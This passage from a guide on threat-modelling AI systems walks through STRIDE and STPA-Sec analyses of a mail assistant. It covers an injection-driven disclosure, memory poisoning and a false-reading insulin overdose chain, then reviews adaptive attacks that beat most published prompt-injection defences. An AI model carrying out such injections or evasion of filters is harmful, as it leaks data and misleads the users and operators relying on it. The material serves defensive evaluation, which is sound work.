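Kressel and colleagues also point out that when a company buys an AI service, it often shares responsibility for a control with the supplier. The mail assistant's supplier can protect its training data, but only the company can restrict which files the assistant opens. Each row of the company's table therefore needs to name who is responsible for the control, and if that is the supplier, the company needs some evidence that the supplier has put the control in place.

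NIST also adapts its catalogue through overlays, which select and adjust the controls for one type of system or setting. As of April 2025, according to Kressel and colleagues, NIST had not revised the catalogue for AI systems or published guidance on securing them, and MITRE wrote SAFE-AI to fill that gap. The 100 controls in SAFE-AI therefore come from a catalogue for computer systems in general. Federal agencies would give more weight to an AI overlay from NIST, so a team planning to use SAFE-AI should first check what NIST has published since.

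### The mail assistant's threat table

The table below has one threat from each STRIDE category. The last column shows which of the five "no control" situations applies, if any.

| Threat | Control | What it leaves open | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: a fraudster forges a customer's address to get that customer's delivery schedule | The mail server checks whether the sender's domain authorised the message | Mail from a customer's hijacked account, and from domains that do not support the check | A control exists but does not apply everywhere |
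| Tampering: someone planted a hidden behaviour in the model, and a phrase in an email sets it off | The company questions the supplier about its training data and tests the model | Any trigger that the testers do not think of | No known defence against the best-hidden behaviours, and only candidate defences against others |
| Repudiation: a harmful message goes out, and the employee denies having asked for it | The software logs every prompt and every use of a tool | The log shows what the model read, but not which text led to the message | Nobody considered the threat, and the developers had logged only sent mail |
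| Information disclosure: a stranger's email gets the assistant to put a confidential file in its reply | The software blocks file searches once the assistant has opened outside mail | Anything confidential that was already in the prompt | The control works but makes the assistant much less useful |
| Denial of service: someone sends thousands of long emails to use up the budget for the model | The software stops at a daily spending limit | Customers get no automatic replies for the rest of the day | None, because the control is in place |
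| Elevation of privilege: a stranger's email makes the assistant send fraudulent messages to colleagues in the employee's name | A filter looks for injected instructions | Any wording that the filter does not recognise | Only candidate defences exist |

The spending limit works because ordinary software can add up costs and stop at a fixed sum. But it protects the budget by shutting down the assistant, which may be what the attacker wanted. SAFE-AI likewise warns, in its residual-risk entry for denial of service, that some extra cost or loss of service will remain. If the company had recorded only that a control was in place, nobody would have planned for customers getting no replies.

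Once the team writes the repudiation row, the company has considered the threat, but it hasn't applied the control until the developers extend the log. Even the extended log won't be enough to determine whose instruction the model followed.

The disclosure and elevation rows have the same cause, an injected instruction, but need different controls. Blocking file searches would not stop fraudulent messages to colleagues. To prevent an outsider's email from triggering those messages, the company could use ordinary software to let the assistant reply only to the email's sender. The outsider could still ask for a confidential file and receive it in the reply, so the disclosure threat would remain. Because STRIDE sorts threats by their effect, a team that uses it should also note each threat's cause, or it may think that one control has dealt with both.

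The company would also need rows for the boundaries that these six threats barely involve. For instance, the supplier receives every file that the assistant looks up, so a break-in at the supplier could expose those files. Someone must eventually decide whether to accept the risks that remain across all the rows.

### Where a finished table misleads

According to CyberDefenders, ATLAS includes a technique only if published research or a documented incident supports it. This keeps speculation out of the catalogue, but it also leaves out attacks that nobody has found and made public. A team could check every entry and still be open to one of these attacks. It can uncover some of them by starting from the harm it wants to avoid instead of from a list of attacks.

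Catalogues also cover some subjects better than others. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, December 2025) compared several of them and judged that ATLAS did not cover tools and multiple agents. It also gave Cisco's own framework full marks on every point, so the comparison is hardly neutral. MITRE ATLAS had announced new techniques for attacks on agents three months earlier, so a claim that it had no coverage is hard to justify. Consulting more than one catalogue is still sensible, because each divides up the subject differently.

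Some known attacks have no defence in the research literature. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers into a grid of 28 cells, formed by seven layers of an agent system, such as its memory and its tools, and four periods over which an attack can unfold. Seven cells contained no published defence, and three of those seven contained documented attacks. Chu sorted the papers alone and does not claim that any cell's count is accurate to better than one paper. The survey also includes only 18 papers on defences and largely leaves out conference talks and suppliers' own reports, so it may miss defences that some companies have.

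Slow attacks are easy to overlook because a data-flow diagram shows where data goes but not how long it stays. Suppose the company later lets the mail assistant keep notes about each customer. A stranger could send an email in May that plants a false note, and the assistant might act on it in July while answering someone else. By then the original email might no longer be in the prompt, and people might have forgotten it. Chu cites an experiment called MINJA, in which attackers planted entries in an agent's memory through ordinary queries, with a success rate of 98.2 per cent. The notes would add a data store to the diagram, so the company would have to repeat the exercise before switching them on.

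A filled cell can mislead even when the catalogue has the right attack, because it shows only that someone has named a control. SAFE-AI lists input validation, coded SI-10, against indirect prompt injection. The same code applies to a date field, where validation works well because software can reject anything that isn't a date, and to an email in ordinary English, where no rule about format separates a customer's request from an attacker's instruction.

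ATLAS has similar entries. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes them, shows the technique "Craft Adversarial Data" labeled "realized", with "Adversarial Input Detection" as a mitigation. Tramèr's proof implies that such detection is a hard problem. PromptRiskDB also lists checking that a model doesn't respond to backdoor triggers, which "can help increase confidence" that nobody has poisoned it. The modest wording is appropriate, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger could try thousands of phrases and learn very little.

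In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) built a scoring system on the ATLAS catalogue. They found the catalogue's mitigations too general to check directly, so they first linked each one to specific evidence, such as a project's list of software components or the results of a security scan. They then scored each control from 0 to 3 and used fixed rules to turn the scores into a feasibility level for each attack technique, also from 0 to 3. A higher level means the controls leave the attack easier to carry out.

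The researchers applied this to five open-source AI projects, then recalculated the results as if every project had top marks for a certain group of controls. In KServe, a program for running AI models, the number of attack techniques at the lowest feasibility level rose from 2 to 9, and an overall index of feasibility and impact fell from 198 to 184. In another project, Cassava Example, the index fell from 324 to 266. But the worst-case risk stayed the same, because the most feasible techniques depended on controls outside the group. A manager who followed only the index would have seen progress even though the easiest attack had not become any harder.

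Huang and colleagues also proved mathematically that their scoring rules are consistent, so strengthening a control never makes a technique look more feasible. The proof doesn't show that a control with a score of 3 would stop an attacker, and the researchers don't claim to predict how often attacks will happen.

Teams that defend ordinary networks have the same difficulty with ATT&CK. They often make a heatmap by colouring in each technique for which they have a detection rule, and the chart can look reassuringly full. A blog post from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense introduces measures of how deep and effective the detection is, which a heatmap doesn't show.

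The mail assistant's team could add an evidence column to its table, recording who has tried to defeat each control, when, and whether they knew how it worked. The entry for the spending limit would be easy to fill in, since a developer can set a small limit and check that the software stops there. For the injection filter, the team might have only the seller's brochure, and would need to have someone attack the filter before relying on it.

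## Working backwards from harm to find threats no catalogue lists

A team can look for attacks that no catalogue lists by starting from a harm and working backwards to its possible causes. Safety engineers do this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed to prevent accidents in complex systems. It is based on the observation that a system can cause an accident even when every part works as designed, because the parts interact badly. William Young and Leveson later adapted the method to deliberate attacks as STPA-Sec.

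In STPA, a controller is any person or program that gives commands, and a "control action" is a command. Neither is a security control, and saying "command" instead of "control action" helps avoid confusing the two. When the mail assistant tells the mail software to send a message, that is a control action, even if the message contains the price list.

### The steps of the analysis

Published versions number the steps differently, but an analysis usually goes like this:

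1. Name the losses that would be unacceptable.
2. Name the hazardous states. A hazard, in the STPA Handbook's definition as quoted in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough.
3. Draw the controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive.
4. Work out when each command would be unsafe. There are four possibilities: the controller fails to give a necessary command, gives one that causes harm, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it going for too long or too short a time.
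5. Work out how an attacker could cause each unsafe command, and write a constraint that would prevent it.

Suppose the mail assistant's company most fears that a customer will halt a production line because the assistant promised parts that never arrived. The hazardous state is a customer relying on a false delivery date. The assistant sends replies through the mail software and gets its feedback about the warehouse from the delivery schedule. Sending a reply is unsafe when the schedule is out of date. An attacker could make it out of date by blocking the warehouse's updates to the file server, and the assistant would then quote last week's dates to everyone who asked.

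This attack involves no injected instruction, and the model works as intended, so a team going through ATLAS one technique at a time might not think of it. A team using STPA-Sec would ask how the assistant checks that the schedule is current, and would find that it doesn't. The missing feedback is the time of the last update. The constraint is that the assistant must not quote a schedule more than a day old, and ordinary software can enforce this.

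*An STPA-Based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020) shows how to turn scenarios into constraints. It describes 23 general scenarios for the systems that diagnose faults and update software in cars. In one, an attacker bypasses the check on incoming data, and the system reports that the data passed. Reversing this scenario gives the constraint that nothing may bypass the check. In case that fails, a second constraint requires the system to detect the bypass and abort.

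In *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020), the same three researchers compare this approach to strengthening a castle's walls without caring who the enemy is. One constraint can block several attacks, including some that nobody has thought of, but only if someone can enforce it. An analysis of the mail assistant would also produce the constraint that a stranger's email must never cause the assistant to send out a confidential file. The company can write that constraint down, but no established control would enforce it while leaving the assistant fully useful.

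### False data in medical devices

Researchers have applied STPA-Sec to medical devices that use machine learning. The models in these devices often depend on equipment from other companies. A blood sugar reading, for example, may pass through a glucose meter, a phone, a home router and a cloud server before it reaches the model. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on false data injection, in which an attacker alters the data a model receives while in use, without having to tamper with the model or its software.

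The team examined 15 devices and judged 11 of them open to this attack, with possible consequences ranging from loss of sight to death. They based this judgement on known vulnerabilities and published attacks against similar models, but had to guess the type of model used in about half the devices. More direct evidence comes from *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024), which demonstrated the attack on a blood glucose monitoring system by exploiting a known weakness in its Bluetooth connection. Mitra and colleagues also found a recall of more than 64,000 insulin pumps because someone nearby might have been able to connect wirelessly and change the insulin delivery.

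Manufacturers often say little about how they assess such risks. Mitra and colleagues read the summaries that manufacturers must submit to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a device. For more than 65 per cent of the devices, the summary either gave no information about a security risk assessment or named a method the researchers consider inadequate. Until 2014, no summary mentioned such an assessment.

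### From a false reading to an overdose

Mitra and colleagues worked through an attack on d-Nav, an app that recommends insulin doses to people with diabetes. In the terms of STPA-Sec, its main elements are:

- **Loss:** the patient suffers serious harm or dies.
- **Hazardous state:** the patient has hypoglycaemia, which is dangerously low blood sugar.
- **Command:** d-Nav issues an insulin dose, which the patient injects or a pump delivers.
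- **Feedback:** a glucose meter sends readings over Wi-Fi to the model, which runs on a cloud server.
- **Unsafe command:** the dose is larger than the patient needs.
- **Cause:** an attacker has replaced a true reading with a false one.

The researchers built a tool called SAM to generate the attacker's steps. They gave an LLM a description of d-Nav and its data flow, a known type of attack on its model, and a known vulnerability in a home router. The LLM produced nine steps. The attacker identifies the patient's network, exploits the unpatched router, and gets between the meter and the cloud server, then reads the data in transit and alters it. To choose a harmful false value, the attacker infers private details about the patient from the model's behaviour, a technique called model inversion. The model then wrongly predicts the patient's blood sugar, the dose calculator recommends too much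 insulin, and the patient receives it.

No component after the router has to malfunction. The model calculates the dose from the number it received, and the pump delivers that dose.

Reversing the scenario gives the constraint that d-Nav must not issue a dose based on a false reading. The nine steps don't specify a control that would enforce this. There is an established control against an attacker who alters the reading in transit. The meter can attach a cryptographic code computed from the reading and a secret key, and the server can reject any reading whose code does not match.

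However, Mitra and colleagues found that a compatible glucose meter might have vulnerabilities of its own. An attacker who controlled the meter could attach a valid code to a false reading, and the server would accept it. To catch this, d-Nav would need independent evidence of the patient's blood sugar. The chain ends here, and the analysis does not specify a control that would provide this evidence.

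### The SAMD tool

*SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) automated more of this work and tried it on five FDA-cleared devices. The tool searches a device's documents for the technologies that its connected parts use, such as Wi-Fi or Linux. It then looks up each technology in the CVE database, a public register of known vulnerabilities, and retrieves up to ten of the most recent records. An LLM discards the vulnerabilities that an attacker could not use to feed the model false data. For each remaining vulnerability, an LLM writes an attack scenario in five fixed stages, from reconnaissance to the effect on the patient.

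The tool found all 30 technologies named in the documents, though manufacturers keep many others confidential. It retrieved 165 vulnerability records and kept 57, of which the researchers confirmed 36 (about 63 per cent) by hand. They also reviewed 22 of the 108 records the tool had discarded and found none that it should have kept.

The table shows the results for each device. The numbers in the last column follow from the percentages that the researchers report.

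| Device | What it does | Records the tool kept | Records the researchers confirmed | Scenarios judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | Recommends insulin doses | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| ABMD | Measures bone density from CT scans | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| IDx-DR v2.3 | Detects diabetic eye disease in retinal images | 22 | 17 | 13 |
| KIDScore D3 | Analyses embryos for fertility treatment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Measures pulse and breathing from video | 17 | 8 | 8 |
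| **Total** | | **57** | **36** | **32** |

Hallajiyan and colleagues report an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent for the scenarios. This is the mean of the five devices' percentages, so the single scenario for KIDScore D3 counts as much as all 17 for IDx-DR. If each scenario counts equally, the accuracy is 32 out of 36, or about 89 per cent.

"Correct" here also means only that two other LLMs, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed that every step fitted the device's description and the vulnerability record. The researchers themselves checked scenarios for only five cases, one per device, when choosing which LLM to use. They do not report trying any of the attacks on a real device, so the figures don't show how many would work.

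Neither study established whether existing safeguards would stop the attacks. SAM generates its steps regardless of any safeguards, and Hallajiyan and colleagues leave manufacturers to set aside the scenarios they have already dealt with. Some scenarios probably have a remedy, and many may have a control that nobody has yet applied. Of the 36 confirmed vulnerabilities, 14 had no patch, which suggests that updates would fix the other 22. The documents for d-Nav mention an encryption technique, which may already protect readings in transit. In one scenario for IDx-DR, an attacker uses a flaw in a separate image viewer to change the exposure settings of retinal images. The researchers suggest several countermeasures, including authenticating the image data and restricting the use of that viewer.

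SAMD also loses part of the benefit of STPA-Sec. Because it starts from recorded vulnerabilities and known attacks on models, it cannot find a flaw that nobody has recorded. It can still find a new way for a known flaw to harm a patient, such as a weakness in an image viewer that leads to a wrong diagnosis of eye disease. The limit of ten recent records narrows the search further. All but one of the 36 confirmed vulnerabilities dated from 2025, and the tool might have missed the router vulnerability in the d-Nav example, which dates from 2023.

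### What the method costs and what it misses

STPA is rigorous but labour-intensive, according to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026). Hallajiyan and colleagues estimate that an analyst needs about two minutes to assess each vulnerability record and ten minutes to write out each relevant attack. For IDx-DR that comes to about five and a half hours, against roughly three minutes for the tool, although the times they give for the tool's individual steps add up to almost nine minutes. These times exclude drawing the system and deciding which losses matter, which people still have to do. The researchers also recommend that a person review the tool's results.

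Using an LLM saves time but exposes the analysis to attack. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to an LLM-assisted analysis tool, and one hazard it identified was a tampered system description that steers the results. An attacker who could edit the mail assistant's design documents might alter them to keep a threat out of the company's table.

The results also depend on the diagram, because an analyst can only examine the commands and feedback it shows. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with machine learning. Only two of them model the system's development as well as its operation. If the mail assistant's team also left out development, its diagram would begin with a finished model, and the team could easily miss data poisoning. The paper also proposes DeepSTPA, an extended method that adds data preparation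 and training to the diagram.

The type of diagram also affects which threats an analysis finds. In *Data-Flow-Based Extension*, Yu and colleagues analysed a Bluetooth car key twice, once with a diagram of commands and once with a diagram of data flows. The data-flow analysis produced a counterpart to every scenario from the command analysis, as well as new ones. In one new scenario, an attacker uses up computing power so that a step with a time limit finishes too late. The same analysts did both analyses to test their own extension, so other people might get different results. They also cite earlier criticism that STPA-Sec can overlook confidentiality. This is a serious weakness for the mail assistant, because an attacker can steal a price list without making anything malfunction.

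STPA may also produce more scenarios than analysts can handle. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric aircraft that take off vertically, added its own way of prioritising the results because there were so many. *RL-STPA* (2026) notes that STPA considers the worst case. STPA does not estimate how likely that case is, so a team has to rank the scenarios separately before deciding whether to deploy.

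### Whether it finds more than a catalogue

The most relevant comparison is *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues, 2022), which applied three methods to the same ship design. In CORAS, experts brainstorm threats and draw how each could lead to harm. With STPA-Sec, the researchers listed 17 unsafe cases for one command, which starts the pump for the ship's ballast tanks. The number somewhat overstates the variety, because three causes, including an outside hacker taking over the engine controller, appear twice.

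The STPA-Sec analysis showed that a compromised engine controller could give the pump a dangerous command, but not how an attacker would compromise the controller. Sahay and colleagues concluded that STPA-Sec might miss many well-known cyber threats. STRIDE was very good at listing such threats but did not cover physical safety. They recommended using the threats from STRIDE as a starting point for STPA-Sec. They did not count the threats that only one method found, so their study doesn't show which method finds more.

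Yu and colleagues describe another comparison, in which Wei and Madnick applied STPA-Sec and CHASSIS, a method that examines how people might misuse a system, to software updates for cars. STPA-Sec identified more hazards, while CHASSIS was better suited to following information through its life cycle. This result is only indirect evidence on the question, because CHASSIS is not a catalogue of attacks.

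Researchers have tested STRIDE more thoroughly than STPA-Sec. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) cites controlled experiments that measured STRIDE's precision (the share of reported threats that were genuine) and recall (the share of genuine threats that people found). The comparisons of STPA-Sec by Sahay and by Yu each involved one system and one group of analysts. No published experiment seems to have compared what separate teams find in the same AI system using STPA-Sec and using ATLAS.

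Until someone runs one, using both approaches makes sense. The NCSC likewise advises organisations to look at risk component by component and across the whole system. The mail assistant's team could keep the table it built from STRIDE and ATLAS and add a row for the out-of-date delivery schedule.

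## Testing whether a proposed defence holds

Suppose the company that sells the mail assistant's injection filter reports that it caught 99 per cent of 2,000 known injections. That result shows how the filter handles attacks that weren't written to get past it. Someone who wants the price list can write a new email and keep changing it until it works.

The seller ran a static test, which uses a fixed list of attacks. In an adaptive test, testers have the time and means to develop adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. Either test can measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated test conditions. A low rate in a static test may only mean that the seller trained the filter on similar attacks.

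### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers met the same problem with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. An attacker can make a classifier mistake a cat for a lorry by changing the picture's pixels too slightly for people to notice. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences newly accepted at a leading conference, and broke six completely and one partly. These seven defences obscured the gradient, the slope that an attack program follows to find a harmful change. The harmful changes still existed, and the researchers found them by estimating the slope another way. By 2020 many designers were running adaptive tests of their own, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still got past thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) by tailoring their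 attacks to each one.

Randomised smoothing has fared better because it comes with a proof, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The program makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. A tiny change to the picture hardly alters the set of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the winning category gets a share q of the votes (more than half), then no change smaller than R can alter the answer, where

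R = σ × Φ⁻¹(q)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so with q = 0.99 and σ = 0.5 the guarantee covers changes of size up to R = 1.16, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Because the program estimates q from a sample of noisy copies, the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

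The proof doesn't cover changes larger than R, and raising R by adding more noise makes the classifier less accurate. The proof is also hard to apply to the mail assistant, because an attacker who writes an email from scratch doesn't have to make only small changes.

### How to run an adaptive test

Without a proof, a company has to rely on people trying to break the defence. An adaptive test has five steps:

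1. State the attacker's knowledge, access and budget.
2. Optimise the attack against the defence.
3. Add skilled human testers.
4. Measure the harm to normal use.
5. Report success against effort.

For the first step, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. An attacker may see the model's internal numbers, its outputs with their probabilities, or only its outputs. Someone attacking the mail assistant from outside sees only its replies, but could buy the same filter and study its scores, so the testers should have those scores too. Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows how the system works, a rule that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, and argue that a defence is not secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day.

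In an optimised attack, a program or a person proposes several versions of an attack, scores how close each one came to succeeding, and uses the best to write the next batch. If a filter's confidence that an email is malicious drops from 99 to 70 per cent, the attacker knows that the last change helped. Without such a signal, the attacker is guessing, and a failed attack proves little about the defence. *RAISED* (2026) presents a way of training agents to resist injections. The researchers ran an automated attack against their own defence, but the attack got no signal that could help it improve. They therefore did not count its failure as evidence, and claimed robustness only against static attacks.

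Testers should also read the attacks that appear to succeed, because a search can exploit flaws in the scoring. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking program had to make a model produce a certain phrase. It raised its score by repeating the phrase many times in the prompt, which was little evidence of whether the defence worked. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand.

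Human testers find attacks that programs miss. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving these testers details of the defence. They also advise designers to spend some time attacking their own work first, since designers often know best where it is weak.

The fourth step is necessary because a filter that blocked every email would pass any attack test. The mail assistant's testers could run a month of genuine customer emails through the filter and count how many it blocks. Refusals can also make a model look more robust than it is. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) attributes much of Fable 5's apparent robustness against one kind of adaptive attack to the model declining to engage.

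The final report should give the number of attempts as well as the success rate. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that a rate from one session may differ in the next, and suggest repeating the test to get a typical value. They add that the attacks must suit the application. A test of a bank's chatbot, for example, needs attacks about banking.

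### *The Attacker Moves Second*

Nasr and colleagues, who come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested twelve published defences in this way. The paper came out in October 2025, and Nasr and colleagues later had a place for it on the programme of USENIX Security 2026, an academic conference. The defences belong to four groups:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks off parts of the prompt so that the model can tell which text to trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. RPO adds a safety instruction that a program has optimised.
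- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate model to label text as safe or unsafe.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspicious text, and raises the alarm if it fails. MELON runs the agent again with a different request and looks for tool calls that occur both times.

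The researchers used four methods of attack. The first adjusts a prompt using gradients from the model's internal numbers, but they consider this unreliable for LLMs and applied it only to RPO. The second uses reinforcement learning, which scores each attempt by an attacking LLM and trains that LLM to score higher. The third is a search in which one LLM rewrites earlier attacks and another rates the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth was a competition between human attackers.

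Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which the injection is in something the agent reads. The last column covers only the scenarios where the search succeeded.

| Defence | Static attack success | Adaptive search success | Normal tasks completed | Median queries to first success |
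|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 14 |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 39% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 46 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 22 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 20 |

The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported that static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2 per cent of the time, but the search succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker got the model to do a different task from the one assigned, with over 80 per cent accuracy.

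A static score can also reflect the model more than the defence. GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted all the static attacks, so a filter that did nothing would have had a perfect static score in front of it. The adaptive search succeeded against the same undefended model in 75 per cent of cases.

Some of the defences helped. PIGuard more than tripled the number of queries a typical successful attack needed, though with it the agent completed only about half as many normal tasks. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75 to 47 per cent. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger budget would overcome this resistance, but they did not show it. They still regard filters as useful against unsophisticated attackers.

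The rates can't be used to rank the twelve defences, because the researchers used different benchmarks and chose whichever attack they expected to work best. They also left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any outside text. An injection could not have changed the plan in most of their scenarios, so the attack would have failed. Their results therefore provide little evidence about that kind of design, which they describe as suitable for a limited set of tasks.

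More than 500 people entered the human contest, which had $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but did not know whether a defence was present. Every challenge was beaten by at least one person. The contest shared 29 scenarios with the automated search. People as a group succeeded in all 29, and the search succeeded in 69 per cent. This comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each scenario while the search ran once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the search did better than the other two.

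Most individual submissions failed. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1 per cent of submissions worked without MELON and 0.4 per cent with it. MELON probably made that challenge much harder for the average contestant, but it did not prevent the attack.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that small static tests are misleading and that automated attacks are useful but cannot replace human ones. They also distrust automated judges, because the models that score the results can themselves be manipulated. They think a test can never prove a defence robust, and that the most testers can do is try as hard as possible to break it and fail.

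### What later tests found

Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already bypassed eight defences with success rates above 50 per cent, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. Researchers who compared static and adaptive attacks in 2026 also generally found that adaptive attacks succeeded more often, though the gap was sometimes smaller. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the strongest static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time on average on one small model, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8 per cent of the time. The gap on another model was 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were among the best defences in the static test, but adaptive attacks on this group succeeded up to half the time.

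A static test can favour the defence that is weaker against adaptive attacks. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compared two training methods on the model GPT-OSS-20B. The method that did better against static attacks let through 57.4 per cent of adaptive ones, while the other let through 37.0 per cent.

Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can keep trying. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had an LLM attack other models in 21 scenarios. Its first attempts succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time, but when it could observe the replies and change its approach over 15 rounds, the rate was between 8.3 and 19.0 per cent. Using three attacking models instead of one uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks, so a test with a single attacker may miss many weaknesses. Averages also hid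 large differences between the defending models. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but in one scenario the rates were 60 per cent against Opus and 7 per cent against GPT-5.4.

Measures outside the model have held up better so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, using an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only defence that held was a check in ordinary application code on each reply before it reached the user, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check suits a password, which software can search for, but would help less with a price list, because a model could reword its contents.

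*AutoDojo* (2026) similarly found that adaptive attacks worked against most defences that had suppressed static ones. It makes an exception in principle for CaMeL and another design that tracks where information comes from, because rewording an injection cannot defeat them if their rules are correct. However, CaMeL made the agent less useful.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

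1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 63 per cent chance in 100. The chance reaches 50 per cent after 69 attempts. Reducing the success rate per attempt to 0.1 per cent raises that number to 693.

Attempts are unlikely to be independent once an attack works, because the attacker can reuse it. Suppose 200 employees have the same mail assistant, and an average injected email has a 1 per cent chance of success. If the attacker wrote 200 unrelated emails, about two would succeed. But an attacker who has found one that works can send it to all 200 employees, and it may succeed nearly every time. The 1 per cent rate reflects how hard it is to find a working attack, but it is a poor guide to the damage afterwards.

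The formula can also overestimate the risk. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, the formula would give 38 per cent within ten and 99 per cent within a hundred. A likely reason for the gap is that the average combines easy and hard targets. Suppose attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half, for an average of 1 per cent. The formula would use that average to predict that 63 per cent of scenarios would be breached within 100 attempts on each, but the actual figure would be about 43 per cent. Testers therefore need to measure success at several numbers of attempts instead of calculating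 it from the single-attempt rate.

### What developers reported in 2026

Developers publish some of these measurements in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, includes three tests in which attackers refined their methods. The figures below are for the model with extended reasoning on. The added safeguards are probes that look for injected instructions in what the agent reads. In the browser test, they also include a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

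| Setting | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Scenarios breached, no added safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios breached, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 0.56% | 13 | 0.18% | 4 |
| Using a computer's screen | 14 | 200 | 0.54% | 1 | 0.25% | 1 |
| Browsing | 129 | 10 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% | 0 |

The attacker succeeded at almost the same rate per attempt in the coding and screen tests, but breached about a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the 14 screen scenarios. In the screen test, 0.54 per cent of 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, all in the same scenario, where the attacker succeeded roughly once in every 13 tries. A company whose use of the model resembled that scenario would underestimate its risk if it relied on the average.

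Anthropic considers these tests severe, because real attackers usually cannot practise on the target, and they risk detection if they keep trying. The tests were mild in other ways. The coding attacker used methods it had optimised against earlier models, so it had not fully adapted to Opus 5. Anthropic was still setting up a live contest against Opus 5, so the card has no results from one. The browser attacks came from professional testers, but it is unclear from the card whether the testers designed them to defeat the added safeguards.

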